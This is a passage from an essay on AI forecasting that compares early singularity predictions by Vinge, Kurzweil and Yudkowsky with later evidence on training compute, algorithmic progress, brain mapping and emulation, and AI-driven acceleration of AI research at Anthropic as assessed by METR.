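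OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took far more computation to train than it needs to run. It has 175 billion parameters and needs about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ in all, to produce each word or piece of a word. The Earth Simulator performed about 3.6 × 10¹³ operations a second, so in principle it could have run GPT-3 in 2002 at about a hundred pieces of words a second, much faster than anyone speaks. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, which would have taken the Earth Simulator almost ninety years at full speed. A machine as fast as Kurzweil's estimate of the brain would have needed about two months.

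Computers fast enough to run GPT-3 therefore existed 18 years before GPT-3, but nobody could have used them to find its parameters. A single attempt would have taken ninety years, not counting Vinge's false starts. This explains much of the delay after 2002. It also supports a weaker version of Vinge's premise, in which fast hardware is necessary because people have to search for the program. Yudkowsky's discount does not help much here, since he was estimating the computation needed to think, not to learn to think.

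### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on training compute. She wanted to know when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained her method in *Biological Anchors* and returned to it in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In outline, it has four steps:

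1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does as it runs.
2. Estimate how much training compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to produce a neural network that does as much.
3. Reduce that figure over time for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computation.
4. Project how much computation developers will be able to afford, and find the year in which it is enough.

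Cotra used several guesses, or "anchors", for the amount of training. Some started from the brain and varied with how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history. Her weighted average of the anchors gave a central date in the early 2050s. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

In December 2021, Yudkowsky argued that figures taken from biology are no guide to how much computation an AI would need. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and they use computation differently too.

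He also disputed Cotra's assumption that algorithmic progress would halve the computing power needed every two or three years. At that rate, he estimated, methods had become only about fifty times more efficient since 2006. Anyone with fifty times the computing power should then have been able to reproduce the AI of 2021 using the techniques of 2006, when researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. He expected people to find a very different route that needed less computing power well before 2050.

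Later figures support his complaint about the rate. Alexander relies on a 2025 comparison by John Crox, which used data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make each unit of computation 1.3 times as effective every year, but the measured rate was about 3.0. The physical computation used in the largest training runs was also growing 3.6-fold a year. Together, the two trends raised "effective compute" about 10.7-fold a year, compared with the combined 3.6-fold growth Cotra had expected.

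Differences in annual growth compound quickly. Alexander puts the total growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes almost 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 at 10.7-fold. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of Cotra's model, with a central date of 2043. When Crox put the measured rates into it, the date became 2030.

Cotra said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She drew mostly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on it directly as they could on a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains.

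Alexander notes that the kind of paradigm change Yudkowsky expected has not yet happened, and that larger training runs have kept producing better models fairly predictably. But he thinks Yudkowsky was right that the date should be well before 2050. By Alexander's account, *Biological Anchors* gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now consider most likely. He blames this partly on the use of single values for uncertain growth rates.

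*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It is too early to know whether she did, because the twelve orders of magnitude can't be checked until someone builds transformative AI. The corrected date of 2030 also depends on a figure of that kind. Alexander says that the most plausible anchor, a brain that plans over hours or days, gives nearly the same date as the average of all of them, but he admits this may have been luck.

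Such an error matters less when growth is rapid. If the requirement is a thousand times higher than Cotra thought, growth of 10.7-fold a year makes up the difference in about three years, compared with more than five at the rate she assumed. But even three years is a long delay when the question is about 2030.

### How much progress now comes from hardware

Faster algorithmic progress leaves less for hardware to explain, and researchers have tried to measure the split. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to give 179 models scores on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family use the same algorithms and data but different amounts of training compute, so the differences between them show what extra computation achieves. The researchers fitted this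 formula:

C = k log F + b

A model's capability score depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. In the Llama families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). Among leading models, better algorithms added 0.297 a year to the score achievable with a fixed amount of compute. The compute needed to reach a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

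Leading models' scores rose by about 0.55 a year, and better algorithms alone would have raised them by about 0.3. By this estimate, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the progress and extra computation for the rest, but the estimate is very uncertain. Based on the Llama 2 models, the computation needed to reach a given score falls about fourfold a year. Based on the Llama 3.1 models, it falls about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no fall to fiftyfold. The share due to algorithms could be anything from about a fifth to nine-tenths.

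The formula resembles Murphy's Counterpoint, which Vinge intended as a picture of stagnation, in that capability rises with the logarithm of computing power. But when computing power grows exponentially, its logarithm grows at a steady rate, and better algorithms add to that. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 in the score means that models can handle tasks that take people more than seven times as long.

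The balance seems to have moved further towards algorithms in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. According to his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, at most about a thousand times as many as GPT-3. Over the six years since GPT-3, a sixfold annual gain from algorithms would multiply the value of each operation by about 47,000. A brain working at Kurzweil's rate would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 160 years, or two long lifetimes.

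A forum member noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the limit of 10²⁶ includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training on text. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more. This exception is important because they are the company's most capable models.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed OpenAI's data on how poorly 13 of the company's models predict unseen text from its own code. This error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Either larger training runs or better methods could produce such a fall, and the data don't show the cause.

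Hardware and algorithms are also hard to separate because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though he gives algorithms most of the credit for recent gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. In this model, doubling only the computing power for experiments speeds up software progress by about 37 per cent, while doubling only the labour speeds it up by about 46 per cent.

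Some algorithms also give large gains only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but one of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. A laboratory with little hardware might test it and reasonably abandon it. If the supply of chips stopped growing before 2030, algorithmic progress would probably slow too.

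## Whether the brain has to be understood first

Kurzweil gave the most definite account of where the software for human-level AI would come from. He expected engineers to work out how the human brain computes and copy its methods, a project known as reverse engineering the brain.

### Kurzweil's argument

In 2002 Kurzweil argued roughly as follows:

1. Software is the harder half of the problem.
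2. A working design already exists in the human brain, and people can inspect it.
3. The tools for inspecting it improve exponentially. Within 20 to 25 years, scanners the size of blood cells will travel through the brain's capillaries and observe its neurons from close by.
4. People will therefore understand the brain's principles of operation within thirty years, and engineers can use them in machines.

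The scanners were thus due between 2022 and 2027, and the principles by 2032.

Kurzweil argued from the size of the genome that the brain's initial design is simple enough for engineers to discover. This was his answer to an objection a sceptic might raise, that the brain is too complicated to understand because, by Kurzweil's own count, it has about 10¹⁴ connections. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits to record, so the whole genome fits into about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive or has no known function. Kurzweil put the useful part at about 23 million bytes, which is smaller than many commercial programs. Even at one byte per connection, a description of the adult brain would be more than four million times as long as that, so the genome can't specify each connection. It can hold only the rules for growing a brain with the right general structure,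 which experience then fills in.

### Copying the brain, learning from it, or ignoring it

Emulating a brain, which means copying it in detail, takes an enormous amount of data but little understanding, much as one can photocopy a page in a language one can't read. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces a brain's outputs by reproducing their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation as a model that only matches the outputs. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

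Reverse engineering the brain takes less data than copying all of it, but far more understanding. An engineer who knew how the cortex recognises patterns could use the same method in a quite different machine and leave out the rest of the brain.

It may also be possible to build intelligence without copying the brain or learning its principles. Yudkowsky held this view. In *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (June 2002), he complained that Kurzweil always argued for modelling every area of the cortex and would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence might produce AI sooner. Yudkowsky suspected that Kurzweil's reason was tactical, because it is easier to convince an audience that scientists can model the brain than that anyone can understand intelligence. He thought the fuller argument was "too complex for Kurzweil to explain on television".

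The objection is sound, whatever Kurzweil's motives were. If reverse engineering the brain would produce AI by some date, the availability of other methods could only make AI arrive earlier. Kurzweil's argument therefore set at most a latest date, and only if his schedule for neuroscience was right. But Yudkowsky had no general theory of intelligence to offer instead, while Kurzweil could at least point to the brain as a working example.

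### The dispute over the genome

By 2010 Kurzweil had revised his figures slightly. He estimated that the genome could be compressed to about 50 million bytes and that half of this, equivalent to a million lines of code, specified the brain. In August of that year the biologist PZ Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called the premise "utterly false". Myers argued that the genome contains molecular tools rather than a design for the brain, which forms as billions of cells use those tools while responding to one another and to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that would take up about 12 bytes in Kurzweil's scheme. Nobody could work out RHEB's function from those bytes, because it depends on interactions with several other proteins, which biologists had to discover by experiment. Myers concluded that deriving a brain from the genome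 would require simulating the brain's entire development.

Kurzweil replied that he had used the genome's size only to answer people who thought a system comparable to the brain would need trillions of lines of code, and that he had never proposed to derive a brain from the genome. He also pointed to repetition in the brain. The cerebellum, which helps control movement, repeats a module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complex module about a billion times.

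Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compared the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and claiming that the count limits the complexity of every operating system and game that runs on it. He added that cortical neurons share a general form but differ individually in ways the genome does not specify.

The processor comparison helps Kurzweil more than Myers intended. Games reach a processor from outside, as experience reaches a brain, and Kurzweil's figure covered only the brain's design before experience. Myers's argument about development was stronger, since only a living cell can use a genome, and the 23 million bytes don't include that cell's chemistry. Neither of them pressed the further difficulty that a short program can be very hard to find. There are 2^184,000,000 different files of 23 million bytes, and knowing that one of them would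 work does little to help find it.

Later AI supports the idea of a short design that learning fills in. Programmers can write a small language model in a few hundred lines of code on top of standard software libraries, while GPT-3's learned parameters take up about 350 billion bytes. But programmers did not get that code from the genome or a brain scan.

### How much of any brain people have mapped

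Neuroscientists call a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system a connectome. To make one, they cut a dead brain into very thin slices, photograph each slice under an electron microscope, and use software to trace every neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, which takes most of the labour. The largest connectome by number of neurons covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented it in September as the result of a ten-year collaboration. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons.

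A wiring diagram shows which neurons can affect one another. To learn what the neurons do, researchers also have to record their activity in a living animal. The table shows progress on both, using data mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, first in 1986 | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000, with nerve cord | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
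| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain scanned; corrections continue | About 80 per cent |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Tiny samples, in patients |

The mouse sample is especially useful because it combines data on brain activity and wiring. Researchers showed the mouse short video clips while they recorded its visual cortex, and then mapped more than half a billion connections in the same tissue, according to Princeton University (2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger, and according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, mapping it is expected to take many years. In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

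Cost is a large part of the difficulty of mapping a human brain. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. Schons, who led the 2025 report on brain emulation, calculates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that researchers would have to bring this down to about one cent to map a human brain for a billion dollars. He thinks the first human connectome might cost around $100 billion if software takes over nearly all the checking. The images alone would fill at least two billion one-terabyte disks.

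### Models that run

Nobody has yet emulated any brain, even the worm's. The closest attempt is a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain, which a group at Berkeley built from the wiring of about 140,000 neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity was reasonably close to recordings from real flies as they fed. But the researchers had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere.

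In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a virtual body, and its chief executive appeared to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a much more limited result. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes signals from the virtual world to the brain model and reads the activity of a few of the neurons that send commands to the body. A real fly has more than a thousand of these neurons, and Eon chose by hand how strongly each one it used affected the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the commands into leg movements. The simulation largely leaves out learning, hunger and hormones.

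The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that most of the behaviour comes from the body. Its controllers can already generate walking and grooming, so even a random signal could produce fly-like movements. Eon could test this by running the same body with a scrambled connectome and comparing the results, but its account includes no such comparison. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the wiring produced the behaviour.

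Other groups have built models the size of a human brain. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports a run with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections on a Chinese supercomputer, so computers can now handle the full number of connections. But *CerebroSim* notes that high-resolution recordings of brain activity remain scarce, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) states that the main barrier "is not hardware or algorithms" but a shortage of good experimental data.

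The missing data for a human brain include nearly all the wiring, the strengths of the connections, and the molecules that determine how each neuron responds. Researchers also don't know how much of this a faithful copy would need. In November 2026, Stanford University announced a project to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on it, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Such scans can't pick out single neurons, so the project won't supply the missing data, and by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition the result would be a simulation.

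### Kurzweil's schedule

Kurzweil predicted that scanners the size of blood cells would be recording neurons from inside the brain by 2027, but no one has built one. In his 2010 reply to Myers, he allowed two more decades for understanding the brain's principles, which is close to his earlier limit of 2032.

Myers complained at the time that Kurzweil gave no starting value for his exponential growth and no way to measure it. Some measurements now exist. The Allen Institute estimates that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once in small animals as they could 25 years ago. At that rate, going from today's million to the 86 billion in a human brain would take roughly another 60 years. Zanichelli and colleagues also count how often each neuron is sampled, and by that measure capacity has grown a hundredfold since 2008. The gap is wider but growth is faster, so closing it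 would take about 50 years. Kurzweil was right to expect exponential growth, but it has been far too slow for his scanners. Growth may also stop before the gap closes, because physical limits restrict how much anyone can record inside a living mammal's brain.

Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for emulating a human brain, and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He doubts AI will speed this up much, since many steps involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions.

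One could discover the brain's principles without recording every neuron, so these figures do not rule out 2032. The worm is a more direct reason for doubt, because scientists have had its wiring for forty years and still can't fully explain how it turns sensation into behaviour. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes the same point with the MOS 6502, a simple processor used in early home computers. Researchers had its complete wiring and could observe every part. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience, such as disabling parts one at a time to see what fails, but could not recover the set of instructions the chip carries out. This result counts against reverse engineering more than emulation, because an exact copy of the chip would run its programs whether or not anyone understood it.

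### What language models took from the brain

Developers built today's leading AI systems without first understanding the brain. They train a neural network to predict the next piece of a text, then train it further on tasks where they can score the results. The network's units are based on a very simplified model of the neuron from the 1940s. Backpropagation, the method for adjusting the connections between units, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this in the same way. The transformer, the network design that most of these models use, came out of research on machine translation in 2017. Schons compares the models to aeroplanes, which fly without copying a bird's feathers or muscles.

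People built machines that converse, write programs and pass professional exams without detailed knowledge of the brain, so Kurzweil's condition did not hold for the approach they took. This does not settle whether the same approach can produce superhuman AI, and the remaining progress could still require that knowledge.

The brain did contribute a great deal to the models, because they learn from text that people wrote. A model can therefore pick up patterns of human reasoning without any information about the neurons behind them, whereas Kurzweil had thought engineers would need the brain's design.

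Yudkowsky was right that AI could advance without reverse engineering the brain, but he expected the advances to come from a general understanding of intelligence, and they did not. Engineers choose a network and a training goal, and training finds a solution that they often can't explain.

### Whether the remaining weaknesses need the brain

People learn some things far more efficiently than language models do. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words while growing up, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. The comparison is not quite fair, because the child also sees, touches and acts, and starts with a brain that evolution has shaped. Still, a 3,000-fold difference suggests that the brain uses some method that the models lack.

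The clearer difference is in continual learning, the ability to learn from new experience without losing existing knowledge. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) points out that a language model works on only two timescales. It learns slowly and expensively during training, then answers quickly without changing its parameters. Attempts to keep it learning after training tend to damage what it learned before. A physician, by contrast, keeps improving by seeing patients. The paper proposes a remedy based on complementary learning systems, a theory from neuroscience in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the cortex absorbs them gradually, so new memories do not overwrite old ones.

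AI developers already have partial substitutes, such as letting a model search documents, keep notes, or train further on new material. *NeuroAI and Beyond* dismisses these as ways to "simulate memory without implementing learning". That may be true of notes and searches, but it matters only if the system performs worse as a result. A hospital would have little reason to care whether a system stored what it learned from one patient in its parameters or in its notes, as long as it treated the next patient better.

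Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, also criticised language models in a 2025 interview because they do not learn from experience as they work. But his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* challenges anyone who wants to copy the brain, because it argues that researchers who build their ideas about the mind into AI usually lose to those who use general methods and more computation. On this view, continual learning is necessary, and the way to get it is to search for better learning methods, whether or not they come from the brain.

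The history so far favours Sutton's view of the remedy. The brain proves that a physical system can learn continually from modest amounts of data, but this does not make neuroscience the quickest way to build one. Yudkowsky's 2002 objection applies here too, since someone may find a different method first. Even if the solution comes from the brain, it may not require a new map of the brain. Psychologists and neuroscientists published the theory of complementary learning systems in 1995, so AI researchers can try it before 2030 without waiting for a human connectome.

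## Whether computers must first help with the research

AI researchers may not need neuroscience, but they still have to find better methods. Some people in the dispute doubted that humans could do this alone. They thought human research was too slow, or the software too complex, so machines would have to take over part of the work before anyone could build human-level AI.

Whether computers must first help with the research depends on what counts as help. Engineers have long relied on programs to place and connect the components of a chip. A leading AI chip has around 100 billion transistors, and someone who placed one every second would need more than 3,000 years. Computers also train neural networks by searching for parameters that nobody could set by hand. In this sense, computers had to help. The disputed claim is that they must do work that would otherwise require a skilled researcher,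 such as writing new software or deciding which experiment to run next.

### Vinge's worry about complexity

In 1993 Vinge applied the claim to hardware. He argued that if the pessimists at the 1992 workshop were right about neurons, hardware progress would stall because people could not automate the design work. He wrote that this period would probably look like a golden age but would also be "an end of progress". Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but the cause was overheating. Chipmakers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip.

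Vinge thought intelligence amplification was an easier route than pure AI, so he wanted researchers to combine people with computers. He suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, and designing network software that would make a group more effective than its members. He thought the Internet, which was progressing fastest, might bring about the Singularity before anything else. He believed the computer systems of 1993 would already have broken under their own complexity if the people who ran them had not traded advice on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. But in that example, the computers only connected people, who still did the thinking.

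In chess, human partners improved on computers' play only for a time. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary PCs won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters with their own computers. The programs kept improving until a human partner had almost nothing to add. If research goes the same way, intelligence amplification will be a step towards superhuman machines rather than an alternative to them.

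By September 1998 Vinge was less hopeful about this approach. For Hanson's discussion, he ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet on them. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff from large numbers of small, networked processors. The second was no Singularity at all, because people would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Intelligence amplification tied for third. In a 2007 talk on how the Singularity might fail to happen, he said the warning signs would be that software remained a matter of ordinary engineering and that much more ambitious projects kept failing.

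Large software projects still fail, and Vinge's worry was reasonable for software that people write line by line. But it turned out to matter much less for AI systems, which get most of their abilities from training.

### A small team with a seed AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky at first agreed that building a mind was too much for a few people, or for any single project with realistic funding. He proposed to spread the work across volunteers and the industry he hoped AI programming tools would create. He thought source code was the "natural domain" of AI, and he expected a significant cut in development costs to persuade companies to join in, because computing made up half of all capital spending in the United States.

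Yudkowsky later turned to a private team and a cluster of ordinary computers, but kept the industry as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed another order on the SL4 list in April 2001. People would first write a fairly intelligent AI, then prepare it to modify itself by giving it a database of formal knowledge about algorithms and AI, and a programming language with rules exact enough for it to reason about its own code. Goertzel thought that Yudkowsky wanted self-modification to begin earlier, as the best way of reaching a fairly intelligent AI. Goertzel had considered this at length and could not see how to do it. Patrick McCuller, another list member, liked the database idea but pointed out that Mizar, the mathematical library it was modelled on, was still unfinished after 28 years and 20,000 theorems.

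If Vinge was right about complexity, we would expect researchers everywhere to get steadily better tools first, and progress to stall wherever the tools are inadequate. If a small team can write a seed AI, one obscure program could start improving itself while other researchers are no more productive than before, and outsiders would have little warning.

However, even Yudkowsky's small team would have had help from a machine. A seed AI starts below human level, so it has to do the last part of the research on human-level AI itself. So he and Vinge disagreed about whether people could reach the point where the program takes over without such help. Yudkowsky thought a few people could, while Vinge feared that even a whole industry might not.

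AI development has looked most like the plan that Yudkowsky dropped. Large companies built general language models, programmers became some of their heaviest users, and the companies now use the models to develop the next ones. No small team has built a seed AI on a cluster of PCs.

### Early trials with programmers

Measuring how much AI helps is difficult because people are poor judges of their own speed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, showed this in a randomised trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, most of which would take no more than a few hours, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

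The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent. In fact they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it. The sample was small, and these developers knew their own code so well that AI had less to offer them than it might offer a newcomer. But they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so other people's reports of large gains need independent support.

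METR began a larger trial in August 2025. This time developers from the original group took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though neither result was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought both figures probably understated the gain, because many developers withheld tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, and AI probably helped most with those tasks.

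The 2025 result is now mainly of historical interest because the models have improved so much, but it still matters for interpreting surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 of the company's research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and pointed out that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

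### What AI does inside Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer in the second quarter of 2026 added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would have done before, such as building exploratory tools or fixing old problems.

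Results are easier to interpret when the goal is fixed. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents study how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people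 had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the model's suggestion 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, because each faced the same kind of moment.

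In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, meaning that it does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The Chinese technology site IT之家 puts the February figure at under 1 per cent (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). It reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. One copy of Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and another judged the degree of automation. None of the work was fully autonomous.

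The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is so large that it probably reflects a real change, even with Claude as the judge. But it does not show how much faster the research went. Checking a result may take a supervisor as long as producing it would have taken, and Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with the code.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

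The best evidence on the speed of research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

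The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as Ho and colleagues did. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

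When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace.

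A faster pace alone does not show that AI is the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check this reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but it admitted that much of the hidden evidence was open to more than one interpretation. The public has good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but must largely trust METR's judgement about why.

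Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In August it reported a clear speedup from AI, but less than a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

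The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who now works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and does not confirm METR's measurement.

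Other developers have disclosed less information. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, but the statement includes no rate to compare with Anthropic's. AI's help may also partly explain the faster improvement that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's models, but their data do not show the cause.

### Why faster coding means less than it seems

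An eightfold increase in code is compatible with a doubling of progress, because writing code is only part of research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which programming takes 40. The other 60 are spent choosing experiments, waiting for training runs to finish and working out what the results mean. If AI makes programming eight times faster, the 40 days become 5 and the project takes 65, a speedup of 100/65, or about 1.5 times. Even if programming took no time, the speedup would be less than 1.7 times.

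In practice, researchers can adapt by running several projects at once while they wait, or by choosing experiments that need a lot of code, now that code is quick to write. This lets them gain more than the example allows, but they would still have to wait for computers and decide which results to believe.

One can also run the calculation the other way and ask how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double its progress. Cotra does this in two steps, and the figures from Ho and colleagues can illustrate them. Leading models' scores had been rising by about 0.55 a year, of which better algorithms supplied 0.30 and extra training compute 0.25. Doubling the total means a rise of 1.10. If compute grows no faster than before, it still supplies only 0.25, and algorithms must supply the remaining 0.85:

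0.85 / 0.30 ≈ 2.8

Algorithms must therefore improve 2.8 times as fast as before. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI does not give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that software progress rises with the square root of labour. The labour must then increase by the square of the figure:

2.8² ≈ 8

On these assumptions, for the company's models to improve twice as fast, AI has to make researchers about eight times as productive. Cotra raises her estimate to around ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. She compares this tenfold gain to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

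The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. By the same arithmetic, researchers would have to be about 2.4 times as productive if progress sped up by a factor of only 1.3, and about 22 times as productive if it sped up by a factor of 3. Cotra notes that a figure of ten fits well with informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their gain at about twelve. That agreement is weak support, because people in METR's trials were badly wrong about the same question.

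### Whether people needed the help

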